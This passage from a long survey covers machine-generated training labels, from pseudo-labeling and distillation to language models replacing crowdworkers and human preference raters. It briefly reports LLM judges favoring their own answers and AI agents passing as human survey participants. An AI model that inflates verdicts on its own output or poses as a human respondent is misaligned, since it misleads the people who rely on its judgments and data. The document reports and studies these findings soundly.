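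Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes growing trouble later, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. Some of these problems took two or three years to appear, almost always after the model was in use. Practitioners told the researchers that employers and conferences rewarded new models, while careful data work was hard to measure and brought little recognition. Many relied on the accuracy of the whole system instead of checking the data.

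These figures are not failure rates for programmatic labeling. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and relied on participants' own accounts. Only 16 participants worked at large companies, and 74% had collected data from scratch, which differs from reusing internal models as Google did. The interviews are more useful as a warning that failures can take years to surface. Bach and colleagues measured accuracy on fixed test sets, and Overton had been in production for a little over a year, so a failure that takes three years to surface could not have appeared in either paper.

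Some of the problems would affect programmatic labels just as much. One practitioner in India trained models on insurers' past decisions to accept or reject claims, and estimated that 10% to 15% of those decisions were wrong. Nobody could correct them afterwards. A program that copies such decisions into a training set will work quickly and consistently, but it will copy the errors too. Human validation would not reveal the errors if the validation labels came from the same decisions.

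Poor documentation between organizations had caused cascades for 20.8% of the participants. In one medical robotics project, collaborators changed the structure of the data without understanding its context, and the team lost four months of recordings. Another team, collecting data in a Nordic ocean, wrote a plan in advance and took detailed field notes. When a fault later appeared in the data, a note of when someone had taken a lunch break helped the team find the cause and save much of the dataset.

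## Models that label data for other models, 2013 to 2023

At Google and Apple, an existing model usually supplied one vote among several, but in self-training, one model supplies all the new labels. Engineers train it on a labeled dataset, run it on unlabeled data, and use its predictions as labels for more training. The idea is old, and *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* cites a 1965 paper by H. Scudder on adaptive pattern-recognition machines as an example.

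### Pseudo-labels and distillation

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, described a simple version for neural networks. The network trains on labeled and unlabeled examples together. For each unlabeled example, the class to which the network currently gives the highest probability becomes the "pseudo-label", and training treats it as true. The loss is

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + α(t) × (1/n′) Σⱼ ℓ(y′ⱼ, f(x′ⱼ))

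The first term is the average loss on n labeled examples, and the second is the average loss on n′ unlabeled ones with pseudo-labels y′. The weight α(t) stays at zero for the first 100 passes through the data, while the predictions are still poor, and then rises steadily to 3 by pass 600. Pseudo-labels cut the test error on images of handwritten digits from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labeled images, and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000.

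Lee argues that pseudo-labels push the network's predictions toward 0 or 1, which moves the boundary between classes into regions with few examples. This helps if the classes form separate clusters. The network also recalculates its pseudo-labels at every update, so it may label the same image a 4 early in training and a 9 later. These labels are lost unless an engineer saves them.

Distillation began with a different aim, which was to replace a slow model with a fast one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small "student" on the full set of probabilities from a large "teacher". A teacher may give a photo of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. These ratios show which classes look alike, but the probabilities are too close to zero to affect the loss much. The method therefore softens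 them with a temperature T:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i. Suppose a handwritten 2 gets scores of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 0 for "7":

| Temperature | "2" | "3" | "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 69.6% | 21.0% | 9.4% |

Where the true label y is known, the student's loss has two parts:

L = T² × H(p_T, q_T) + λ × H(y, q₁)

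H is the cross-entropy, p_T is the teacher's softened prediction, and q_T and q₁ are the student's predictions at temperatures T and 1. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal from softened labels. A small λ usually worked best.

On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained alone and 74 when it also learned from the large network's soft labels. The team also distilled ten copies of a speech model, a slightly outdated version of the one behind Android voice search, into a single model. The original model classified 58.9% of slices of sound correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten copies together and 60.8% for the distilled model.

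In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected its bias against answering 3, the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities the teacher gave that digit on images of other digits, which an auditor who read only the top answer for each image would not have seen.

### Why a student can outdo its teacher

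If a student model has the same design as its teacher and fits the teacher's soft labels exactly on the same inputs, it is only a copy. To do better, it needs something the teacher lacked. Google's Noisy Student system gave the student labels filtered by confidence, added noise, more data and a larger network.

The team trained the first teacher model on ImageNet's human labels. They then took photos from JFT-300M, ignoring its existing labels, and discarded every photo on which a small network's confidence was 0.3 or less. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, they kept up to 130,000 of the photos with the highest confidence, and duplicated photos in categories that had fewer. This produced 130 million training images, of which 81 million were distinct.

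The teacher labeled clean photos, and the student was trained to give the same labels to distorted versions, such as skewed ones, while parts of its network were switched off at random. The student then became the next teacher. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 85.0% for the first teacher to 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4% over three rounds. The larger network accounted for only 0.5 points of the gain, since it scored 85.5% without any extra photos.

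A separate experiment, in which teacher and student had the same size, shows how much the noise mattered:

| Training | 1.3 million unlabeled photos | 130 million unlabeled photos |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Teacher's labels, student with noise | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Teacher's labels, student without noise on those photos | 83.2% | 84.3% |

The evidence for greater capacity is less clear. One teacher was 77.3% accurate, and its larger student reached 79.5%. But a network of the student's size reached 79.2% in a longer run on human labels alone, so most of the student's lead over the teacher probably came from its size.

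ImageNet scores also can't reveal mistakes that the teacher learned from ImageNet's own labelers, because the test labels may contain the same mistakes.

Facebook's system was meant to improve small networks that were cheap to run. Yalniz, Jégou and colleagues (2019), in *Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for image classification*, used four steps:

1. Train a teacher with 829 million parameters on ImageNet's 1.2 million labeled images.
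2. Run it on about 90 million Flickr photos and keep the 16,000 highest-scoring photos for each category.
3. Train a student with 25 million parameters on the selected photos.
4. Fine-tune the student on ImageNet's human labels.

After step 3, the student's accuracy was 75.9%, slightly below the 76.4% that the same network reached with human labels alone. After step 4 it was 79.1%, still below the teacher's 79.8%. The teacher's 16 million labels therefore helped only in combination with the human ones. When the team used a weak teacher with an accuracy of 70.6%, the student reached 75.7%, which was five points above its teacher but below the 76.4% from human labels alone.

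The paper's best-known result, 81.2% for the small network, used a billion Instagram photos. The team had selected these photos by hashtag and had also pretrained the teacher on hashtags, although the paper calls the photos unlabeled. The teacher's labels were still better than the hashtags. In a comparison using 8 million of these photos, a student reached 79.2% with photos chosen for each category by the teacher and 76.8% with photos chosen by hashtag.

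### Segment Anything

In image segmentation, a label is a mask that marks every pixel belonging to an object. The web has few ready-made masks, so Meta built a dataset by repeatedly labeling photos with the help of a model, SAM, and retraining SAM on the results. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, describe three stages:

| Stage | How the masks were made | Photos | New masks | Human time per mask |
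|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted manual | Annotators clicked on objects, SAM proposed masks, and annotators could correct them | 120,000 | 4.3 million | Fell from 34 to 14 seconds |
| Semi-automatic | Software filled in the masks it was confident about, and annotators added the rest | 180,000 | 5.9 million | 34 seconds, for harder objects |
| Fully automatic | SAM worked alone | 11 million | 1.1 billion | None |

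The team retrained SAM six times in the first stage and five times in the second. The 130 annotators, all based in Kenya, worked full time and got weekly feedback from the researchers.

In the third stage, software placed a grid of 32 by 32 points on each photo, with further grids on zoomed-in sections. SAM predicted several masks for each point, because a point on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. Software then filtered the masks using a measure of overlap called intersection over union (IoU):

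IoU = area inside both masks / area inside at least one

SAM estimated the intersection over union (IoU) between each of its masks and the real object, and the software kept masks with an estimate of at least 88%. The software also drew each mask with a slightly looser and a slightly stricter cutoff, and required the two versions to have an IoU of at least 95%. Both filters depend on SAM's own predictions, so a wrong mask can pass if SAM gives it a high estimate and it changes little between the two cutoffs.

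To check the results, professional annotators corrected all of the masks, about 50,000, in 500 randomly chosen photos. For 94% of the masks, the intersection over union (IoU) between the original and corrected versions was above 90%. Earlier studies had estimated the agreement between two human annotators at 85% to 91% IoU.

The check is good evidence that gross errors were rare, but the comparison with human agreement favors SAM. The annotators started from SAM's masks and edited them with a tool that also used SAM, so they probably left many acceptable boundaries alone, whereas two people who draw the same object separately have no shared starting point. The reported overlap also excludes objects that SAM missed.

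A second test gives more direct evidence of the masks' quality. Across 23 other datasets, a model trained only on automatic masks averaged about 0.5 IoU points lower than one trained on masks from all three stages.

*SurgSLOT* (2025) adapted this approach to surgical videos but kept people in the final stage, where annotators refine each proposed mask and a senior surgeon reviews it. In a test on 200 instrument masks, the model's help still raised one annotator's speed from 3 to 26 masks a minute.

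### Why OpenAI filtered out machine transcripts

OpenAI instead tried to remove every transcript written by other speech recognition software from the training data for Whisper, its own speech recognition model. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio with existing transcripts. Earlier research had found that mixing human and machine-generated data could harm translation systems, and the team did not want Whisper to learn "transcript-ese", the style of machine-written transcripts.

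The team had to infer each transcript's origin from its style. Many speech recognizers leave out commas, paragraph breaks and normal capitalization because these are hard to hear. A transcript entirely in capitals was therefore very unlikely to have been written by a person.

After training a first Whisper model, the researchers measured its error rate on each data source and inspected the large sources with high error rates. They found misaligned and incomplete transcripts, as well as poor machine captions that the style rules had missed. A good machine transcript with normal punctuation could pass both the style rules and this inspection. *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection* (2026) describes Whisper's filtering as minor and the effect of filtering such large datasets as mostly unexplored.

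Whisper's filtering is consistent with the results from Google and Facebook. Engineers at both companies had chosen the teacher model, knew its accuracy and had a confidence score for every label. Radford and colleagues had not chosen the model behind a machine-generated web transcript, and they had neither its accuracy nor its confidence scores. They did use an audio classifier of their own choosing to label the language of each recording.

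Whisper's developers also traced one of the model's faults to its human labels. Early versions inserted plausible but usually wrong names for the people speaking, because many training transcripts included speakers' names, which a model can rarely work out from 30 seconds of audio. Brief fine-tuning on transcripts without speaker labels fixed the problem.

### Confirmation bias

A student model trained on a teacher model's labels learns the teacher's systematic errors as correct answers. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) showed that a network trained naively on its own pseudo-labels overfits to the incorrect ones, a problem known as confirmation bias.

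Suppose a teacher model has learned from insults like "Maybe let an adult check it next time" that treating someone as a child is harassment. In an invented dialect, "child" is a friendly form of address, and 30% of harmless messages contain it. The teacher flags all of these as harassment and labels every other message correctly. Engineers then keep only labels with a confidence of at least 0.9. The labels on messages containing "child" have high confidence and pass, but only half of the other labels do.

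| Messages in the dialect | Number | Teacher's label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with "child" | 27,000 | Harassment | 27,000 |
| Harmless, without "child" | 63,000 | Harmless | 31,500 |
| Harassment | 10,000 | Harassment | 5,000 |

The filter raises the share of wrong labels from 27% to 43%. If the student learns the teacher's rule perfectly, it agrees with the teacher on all 100,000 messages but is right about only 73,000. It would still score 100% accuracy on a test set labeled by the teacher.

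Random errors would mostly cancel out, but here every harmless message with "child" has the wrong label. More data adds more of these messages, and a larger network can fit them more closely. Adding noise doesn't help either if the altered messages still contain "child".

Repeated rounds can make the error harder to detect. If the first teacher gives one of these messages an 80% probability of harassment, a hard pseudo-label treats the message as certain harassment. The student may then become more confident than its teacher, and its labels can pass a stricter filter in the next round.

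Arazo and colleagues reduced confirmation bias by blending pairs of training examples and by including a minimum number of human-labeled examples in each training batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that confirmation bias gets worse when there are fewer human labels. Yalniz and colleagues' final round of fine-tuning on human labels serves a similar purpose. But human labels can correct this error only if they cover the dialect. If 1% of 10,000 human-labeled messages are in the dialect, about 27 of those 100 are harmless and contain the word "child". A targeted audit would work better, because speakers of the dialect who reviewed 200 harmless messages written in it would find about 60 that the teacher had flagged.

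### Reproducing a label without readable rules

An engineer could correct the same error in a labeling function by editing its code, but a neural teacher has no readable rule to edit. To look for the cause, the engineer could replace "child" with "friend" in some flagged messages and see whether the teacher's answer changes. Even after finding it, they would have to collect new labels, retrain the teacher, relabel the data and retrain the student.

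One advantage of a teacher over a crowdworker is that engineers can run it again on the same example. As with a labeling function that calls a model, to reproduce a label they need the exact input, including any cropping or resizing, and the exact version of the model, in this case a checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights). They also need the threshold, because a message with an 80% probability of harassment gets a label if the cutoff is 50% but is dropped from the dataset if it is 90%.

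Tracing the label's origin may also require older checkpoints. The final Noisy Student model learned from the second student's labels. The second student had learned from the first, and the first from a teacher trained on ImageNet. A different network had chosen the photos. A complete record of these models would reach level 3 on the four-level scale, because it would identify every source without giving a readable reason for any label.

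The companies published different parts of this record:

| System | Published or promised | Kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's teacher and student | Method and settings; plans to release some models | The billion Instagram photos |
| Noisy Student | Code and trained models | The JFT photos |
| Segment Anything | SAM, 1.1 billion automatic masks, 11 million photos | Human-assisted masks, original photos, captions |
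| Whisper | Models and the code to run them | Training audio and transcripts |

Meta's release is the easiest to audit, because anyone approved to use the dataset can compare a mask with its photo. According to the *segment anything* page in TensorFlow's dataset catalog, each mask comes with the point and image section used to produce it, its estimated quality and its stability score. An engineer could use these to find other masks made under similar conditions.

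Outsiders can't fully reproduce the masks from the released photos. SAM generated them partly from the original high-resolution images, while Meta released smaller copies with blurred faces and license plates. The version of SAM that drew the automatic masks was trained only on the human-assisted ones. If it consistently cut off part of some object, users can see the error in the released masks, but only Meta can check whether the annotators made the same mistake first.

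## Language models in place of annotators, 2021 to 2026

The teacher models at Google and Facebook could label only what engineers had trained them to label, so each new task began with a large set of human labels. A large language model can instead label from a prompt, the text a user gives it. An engineer who needs harassment labels can paste in the instructions once written for crowdworkers, add a message and get a label. If the labels are poor, the engineer edits the instructions and labels the dataset again. This is like revising a labeling function, but without writing code.

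### Early tests of price and accuracy

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, tested the idea at Microsoft with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that was expensive to run in a product. GPT-3 labeled data for nine tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review or writing a headline, and the team trained smaller models on the results. Each prompt held n labeled examples and one new input, so the price of a label rose with n:

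price = tokens per example × $0.00004 × (n + 1)

The film review sentences averaged 19.3 tokens (words or parts of words), so a model-generated label cost $0.0023 with two examples in the prompt. The team estimated the cost of a crowdworker's label at $0.11, using Google's list prices.

GPT-3 labeled enough reviews for $1.10 to train a classifier as good as one trained on 250 human labels, which were priced at $0.11 each. Across the tasks, using GPT-3 saved 50% to 96% on small budgets, but human labels produced better models when budgets were large. The human labels came from existing research datasets, and some would have cost more than $0.11 to collect.

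Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, tested ChatGPT without giving it labeled examples. They gave ChatGPT, Mechanical Turk workers and trained research assistants the same written instructions for 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant to content moderation, what position it took on a US internet law, and how it framed the issue. They measured accuracy as the share of labels that matched the assistants' on texts where two assistants had agreed. ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowdworkers by about 25 percentage points on average. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, a thirtieth of the crowdworkers' price.

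Leaving out texts on which the assistants disagreed probably removed many of the hardest ones. Even so, ChatGPT's accuracy on the relevance tasks ranged from 59% to 83%. It did worst on tweets from January 2023, where it misjudged posts about the suspension of particular users. The researchers blamed this on a lack of examples in the prompt.

### Comparisons from 2026

Models have improved a great deal since then. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) had 59 models sort 1,000 invented social media posts about research into five categories, including praise, critique and sarcasm. The best cheap models matched the reference labels on 97% to 99% of posts, and several could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars. But one small model that runs on a user's own computer correctly labeled only 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts.

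These scores mostly show that cheap models can match expensive ones on clear cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and they and Claude Opus 4.1 set the reference labels. Haman kept only the posts on which all three agreed, then checked the labels personally.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides a stronger test by using real texts, 100 from each of 14 political science studies. Thirteen models, 165 crowdworkers and the three researchers, who were PhD students, answered the same yes-or-no questions from the same instructions. Recent models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, while crowdworkers agreed with the researchers much less often. Models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the researchers, and clearer instructions raised agreement among people and between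 people and models.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a human label should not automatically take precedence when a person and a model disagree. The results support using models in place of crowdworkers for judgments like these, but they are weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because a student and a model can misread something in the same way. GPT-5.5 also helped write the instructions, which may have favored the models, though the findings held for three studies with their original instructions. Models still lag behind people on some specialized work. Haman cites a 2026 study of ethnographic texts in which models fell far short even on features that human coders labeled consistently.

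### What "human-annotated" now means

While researchers were comparing models with crowdworkers, some crowdworkers had started using the models for their work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written for a 2019 study, and logged keystrokes as a check. The classifier judged all five summaries typed without pasting to be human, which is reassuring, but five summaries is a very small test. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific, a platform for research studies.

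Later studies used other evidence. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) looked for pasted text and other signs of chatbot use in a survey about drones and privacy. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the Prolific records of 408 weekly ChatGPT users with chat histories the users had donated.

| Platform | Period | Task | Work done with AI help |
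|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | June 2023 | Summaries | 33% to 46% of 46 summaries |
| Prolific | July 2023 | Summaries | 33% to 35% of 168 summaries |
| Mechanical Turk | July to August 2025 | Privacy survey | Over 80% of responses |
| Prolific | July to August 2025 | Privacy survey | Under 10% of responses |
| Prolific | December 2022 to February 2026 | Over 127,000 studies | 1% of 712,930 submissions |

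Differences in platform and task explain much of the spread in these rates. Writing summaries is tedious work that a chatbot can do easily, while the 1% figure covers every kind of study that those workers joined. That figure also counts only ChatGPT use, although 76.5% of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. None of these rates is an estimate for labeling jobs specifically.

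Even if the average rate of AI assistance is low, some datasets can be badly affected. Sehgal and colleagues found that 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. If one of these workers does a large share of a labeling job, as a few of Snow and colleagues' workers did, many labels will come from a chatbot. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the form most labels take, but Prolific's detector screens only open-ended answers. Requesters paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions. These included all 60 that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions banned AI.

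Bans and obstacles somewhat reduce workers' use of language models. In a second experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use the models and showed the abstract as an image. However, the direct request also led to human-written summaries that kept fewer of the abstract's key terms.

AI agents can also complete whole tasks with no person involved. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests for such agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Sehgal and colleagues cite a lower estimate of at most 1% on most platforms.

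"Human-annotated" therefore now means only that a requester paid an account registered to a person, whoever or whatever chose the label. The platform's record may have the right account, date and instructions but not show that a chatbot answered. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that such data look human but contain "systematic, model-shaped distortions".

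Majority voting makes this worse, because if two of three workers paste answers from the same chatbot, the chatbot's answer always wins. The Dawid-Skene model would also rate those two workers as the most accurate. A company that then tests a language model against these "human" labels is partly testing it against another model's answers.

### When the model also writes the task

In all of these studies, people chose the task. Self-Instruct, a method that Yizhong Wang and colleagues published in 2022, had GPT-3 write the tasks as well as the answers:

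1. The researchers wrote 175 tasks, each with an example.
2. Software showed GPT-3 eight tasks from the pool, and GPT-3 wrote new ones.
3. GPT-3 wrote inputs and answers for each new task. For classification tasks it chose the label first and then wrote an input to fit, because inputs written first tended to favor one label.
4. Software discarded tasks that closely resembled existing ones and added the rest to the pool.

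This produced about 52,000 tasks with 82,000 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that the task made sense in 92%, the input suited the task in 79%, and the answer was correct in 58%. Only 54% were valid in every respect. GPT-3 still became much better at following new instructions after training on the full set. The researchers suggest that even faulty examples were mostly in the right format, which would help a model learn to carry out a request but not to get the facts right.

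A Stanford team used a simplified version of the method to build Alpaca, released in 2023. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote 52,000 examples for less than $500, and the team fine-tuned a small Meta model on them. In blind comparisons, five of the team's students preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. These comparisons tested the finished model, not the accuracy of the 52,000 labels.

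An auditor can read any Alpaca example and judge the answer, but can trace a misleading answer only to a prompt and a commercial model whose training data are private. OpenAI has since retired that model, so outsiders can no longer rerun the prompt on it.

### Biases of model annotators

A labeling function reaches level 4 of the transparency scale because its code determines its output. A prompt is also readable, but it falls short of that level because the same English instruction can produce different labels from different models. Haman points to studies in which answers changed between repeated runs or after small changes in wording. A model can write a reason for each label, but that reason may not be what produced the label.

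Models also share some habits with survey respondents. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) list tendencies to agree, to give socially acceptable answers, and to prefer the first option. The last of these, known as position bias, matters when a model picks the better of two responses, as in some alignment training. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases after they swapped the order of two similar answers. An engineer can ask for a verdict in both orders and discard those that change.

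The same study found signs that some models favor their own writing. GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, though the researchers had too little data to be sure of the cause. Swapping the order of the answers does not correct this bias. A judge from a different developer may help, unless its training data included text from the model it is judging.

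The annotator can also change in the middle of a project. As Haman notes, companies that host models routinely update or retire them, so a label depends on the date as well as the prompt. This is the missing-version problem from Overton, except that the model now belongs to another firm. A careful team would record the version and regularly rerun a fixed set of messages. If the answers shift, the team at least knows roughly when the annotator changed.

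### Why five answers from one model are not five votes

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an engineer can ask the same question five times and take the majority answer. In the tests by Gilardi and colleagues, two ChatGPT runs gave the same label 91% of the time at the default level of randomness and 97% at a lower one. Two trained assistants agreed 79% of the time, and two crowdworkers 56%. But ChatGPT's accuracy was far below 91% on every relevance task, so many of the labels it repeated were wrong.

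Suppose a model understands 80% of messages and misreads the other 20%. On each run it gives its usual answer 97% of the time, right or wrong. Compare it with independent workers who have the same accuracy on a single vote:

| | One answer is right | Two answers agree | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs of one model | 78.2% | 94% | 80.0% |
| Five independent workers | 78.2% | 66% | 92.7% |

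Repeated labeling removes only random errors, as it does with workers who share a bias, so a thousand runs would still leave 20% of the messages mislabeled.

Using several different models helps more, because they may misread different messages. Nakamura and colleagues propose sending people the texts on which models disagree, and *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) argues for using limited expert time on difficult cases. Checking disagreements finds ambiguous texts and unclear instructions with little human labeling. It misses messages that every model mislabels in the same way, which is likely when developers train on much of the same web text. People also need to label a random sample to find those errors.

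### How model labels distort research conclusions

A few wrong labels can reverse a finding if they affect one group more than another. In the earlier dialect example, the teacher model that misread "child" flagged 37% of messages as harassment, when the true share was 10%. A study that relied on its labels would greatly overstate how abusive speakers of the dialect were.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model-generated labels lead researchers to a different conclusion than human labels do. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The conclusions differed for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and for half with small ones. Missed effects were more common than false ones.

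A dishonest researcher could easily produce false positives by choosing among the models and a few prompt wordings, and this worked for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no real effect. Yet prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that the team's analysis could explain. No style of prompt was reliably safe, but trying several gave a dishonest researcher more chances to get the desired result.

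The 31% figure depends on the assumption that the human labels were correct, which Nakamura and colleagues dispute. Baumann and colleagues also counted a conclusion as wrong when a result crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance, which a tiny change can cause. Error rates approached 70% for results close to that threshold. The finding is most worrying for small effects, and it is weak evidence of how well a classifier trained on the same labels would perform.

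### Correcting an estimate with a small human sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine many model labels with a few human ones and still get a valid margin of error. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula for estimating an average:

θ̂ = (λ/U) Σ g(Wⱼ) + (1/L) Σ (Zⱼ − λg(Wⱼ))

The first sum covers U items that have only a model label, g(W). The second covers L items that also have a human label, Z. The number λ controls how much the estimate relies on the model.

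Suppose a site wants to know what share of its messages are harassment. A model labels 100,000 messages and flags 30% of them. People label a separate random sample of 500 and find 100 cases of harassment. The model finds 95 of those 100 but also flags 60 harmless messages, so it flags 31% of the sample. With λ = 1, the estimated share is 0.30 + (0.20 − 0.31) = 0.19.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
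|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 30.0% | ±0.3 points, ignoring the model's bias |
| Human labels alone | 20.0% | ±3.5 points |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 19.0% | ±3.0 points |
| Combined, λ = 0.6 | 19.4% | ±2.5 points |

The model's bias cancels because, on average, the second sum subtracts exactly what the first adds. This works for any fixed λ, however poor the model is. A well-chosen λ also makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. In this example, λ = 0.6 makes 500 human labels as informative as about 950.

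The correction depends on the human sample being random and its labels being right. If the workers paste their answers from the same model, Z equals g(W) for every message, so with λ = 1 the correction is zero and the estimate goes back to 30%. The method also doesn't identify which of the 30,000 flagged messages are harmless, so it can correct a statistic but not the individual labels in a training set.

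Baumann and colleagues tested two corrections of this general kind. Both brought false positives down to the expected rate but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using only 100 human labels kept false positives at around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels.

### People who accept the suggested label

In many projects, a model suggests each label and a person approves or corrects it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had extracted each figure, but they had prepared the suggestions themselves to control the errors.

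Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. According to the 2025 preprint of *Bias in the Loop*, their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. People who were skeptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect.

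Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Human review of this kind is therefore good at removing typing mistakes but much worse at removing errors of interpretation, which are more likely to be systematic.

Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without one. Haman cites a 2025 experiment that addresses this more directly, in which suggestions from a language model changed the mix of labels people chose in subjective tasks. A model could then score better when researchers tested it on those labels.

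### Did human labeling have better safeguards?

Yang Liu (2023), in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, argued that distrust of human labelers had produced incentives for good work, spot checks, automatic error analysis, and feedback that workers could dispute. Low prices and fast results might lead people to trust models without comparable checks. Liu called for separate audits of model labels and warned that auditors would have to learn to recognize different kinds of mistakes.

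Some of the old protections transfer well and others do not:

| Protection | With crowdworkers | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with known answers | Catch guessing | Work if the model did not see the answers in training |
| Several votes per item | Remove independent errors | Remove little unless the models differ |
| Bonuses and refused payment | May encourage care | Have no direct equivalent |
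| Feedback | Worker can learn or object | Engineer can revise the prompt and relabel everything |

Liu was largely right about what researchers would do. Baumann and colleagues reported that 48 of the 85 papers they found recommending language models for labeling ignored the need to validate the results. But the comparison makes human labeling look better than it was. Geiger and colleagues had found that many researchers did not even report whether more than one person labeled each item, and requesters on Prolific paid for AI-assisted work that they had forbidden.

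Better checks for model labels soon became available. *Hands-On Tutorial* (Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned course to teach engineers to send items to human annotators when a model's confidence was low. The tutorial came partly from Toloka, which sells human labeling and so had an interest in keeping people involved. The method misses errors that a model makes with high confidence.

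Liu's warning about unfamiliar mistakes has proved less accurate for ordinary text, since recent models tend to disagree with each other over the same passages that divide careful people. Auditors can therefore use disagreement among models to find difficult cases more easily. However, they may also misread a misleading message the same way the model did and approve the wrong label.

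## From human raters to AI feedback in alignment training, 2020 to 2024

Language models also replaced people as the source of preference labels for alignment training. OpenAI bought these labels from contractors in its early work. By 2024, NVIDIA was getting most of its preference labels from other models.

### The contractors behind InstructGPT

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labeling firm. OpenAI screened candidates by having them flag sensitive text, rank responses and write replies to delicate requests, and by asking which topics and cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about. It looked for at least 75% agreement with its researchers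 on flagging and ranking and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, though it applied these cutoffs loosely.

The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to 33,000, while researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI had the contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, but reversed that priority for the final evaluations. The paper prints only the evaluation instructions, which therefore don't show the priority used for the training labels.

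The paper's information about the contractors themselves comes from a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 of them answered. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can use it to check whether, say, younger contractors ranked responses differently.

Pairs of contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. A second group that had not taken the screening test agreed even more often, on 77.3%, so screening does not explain the agreement. Disagreement was also common in earlier OpenAI projects. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers matched Scale AI's labelers on only 38% to 46% of four-way choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries,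 but on about 95% of pairs they had discussed. Discussion may have cleared up misreadings or led people to defer to one another.

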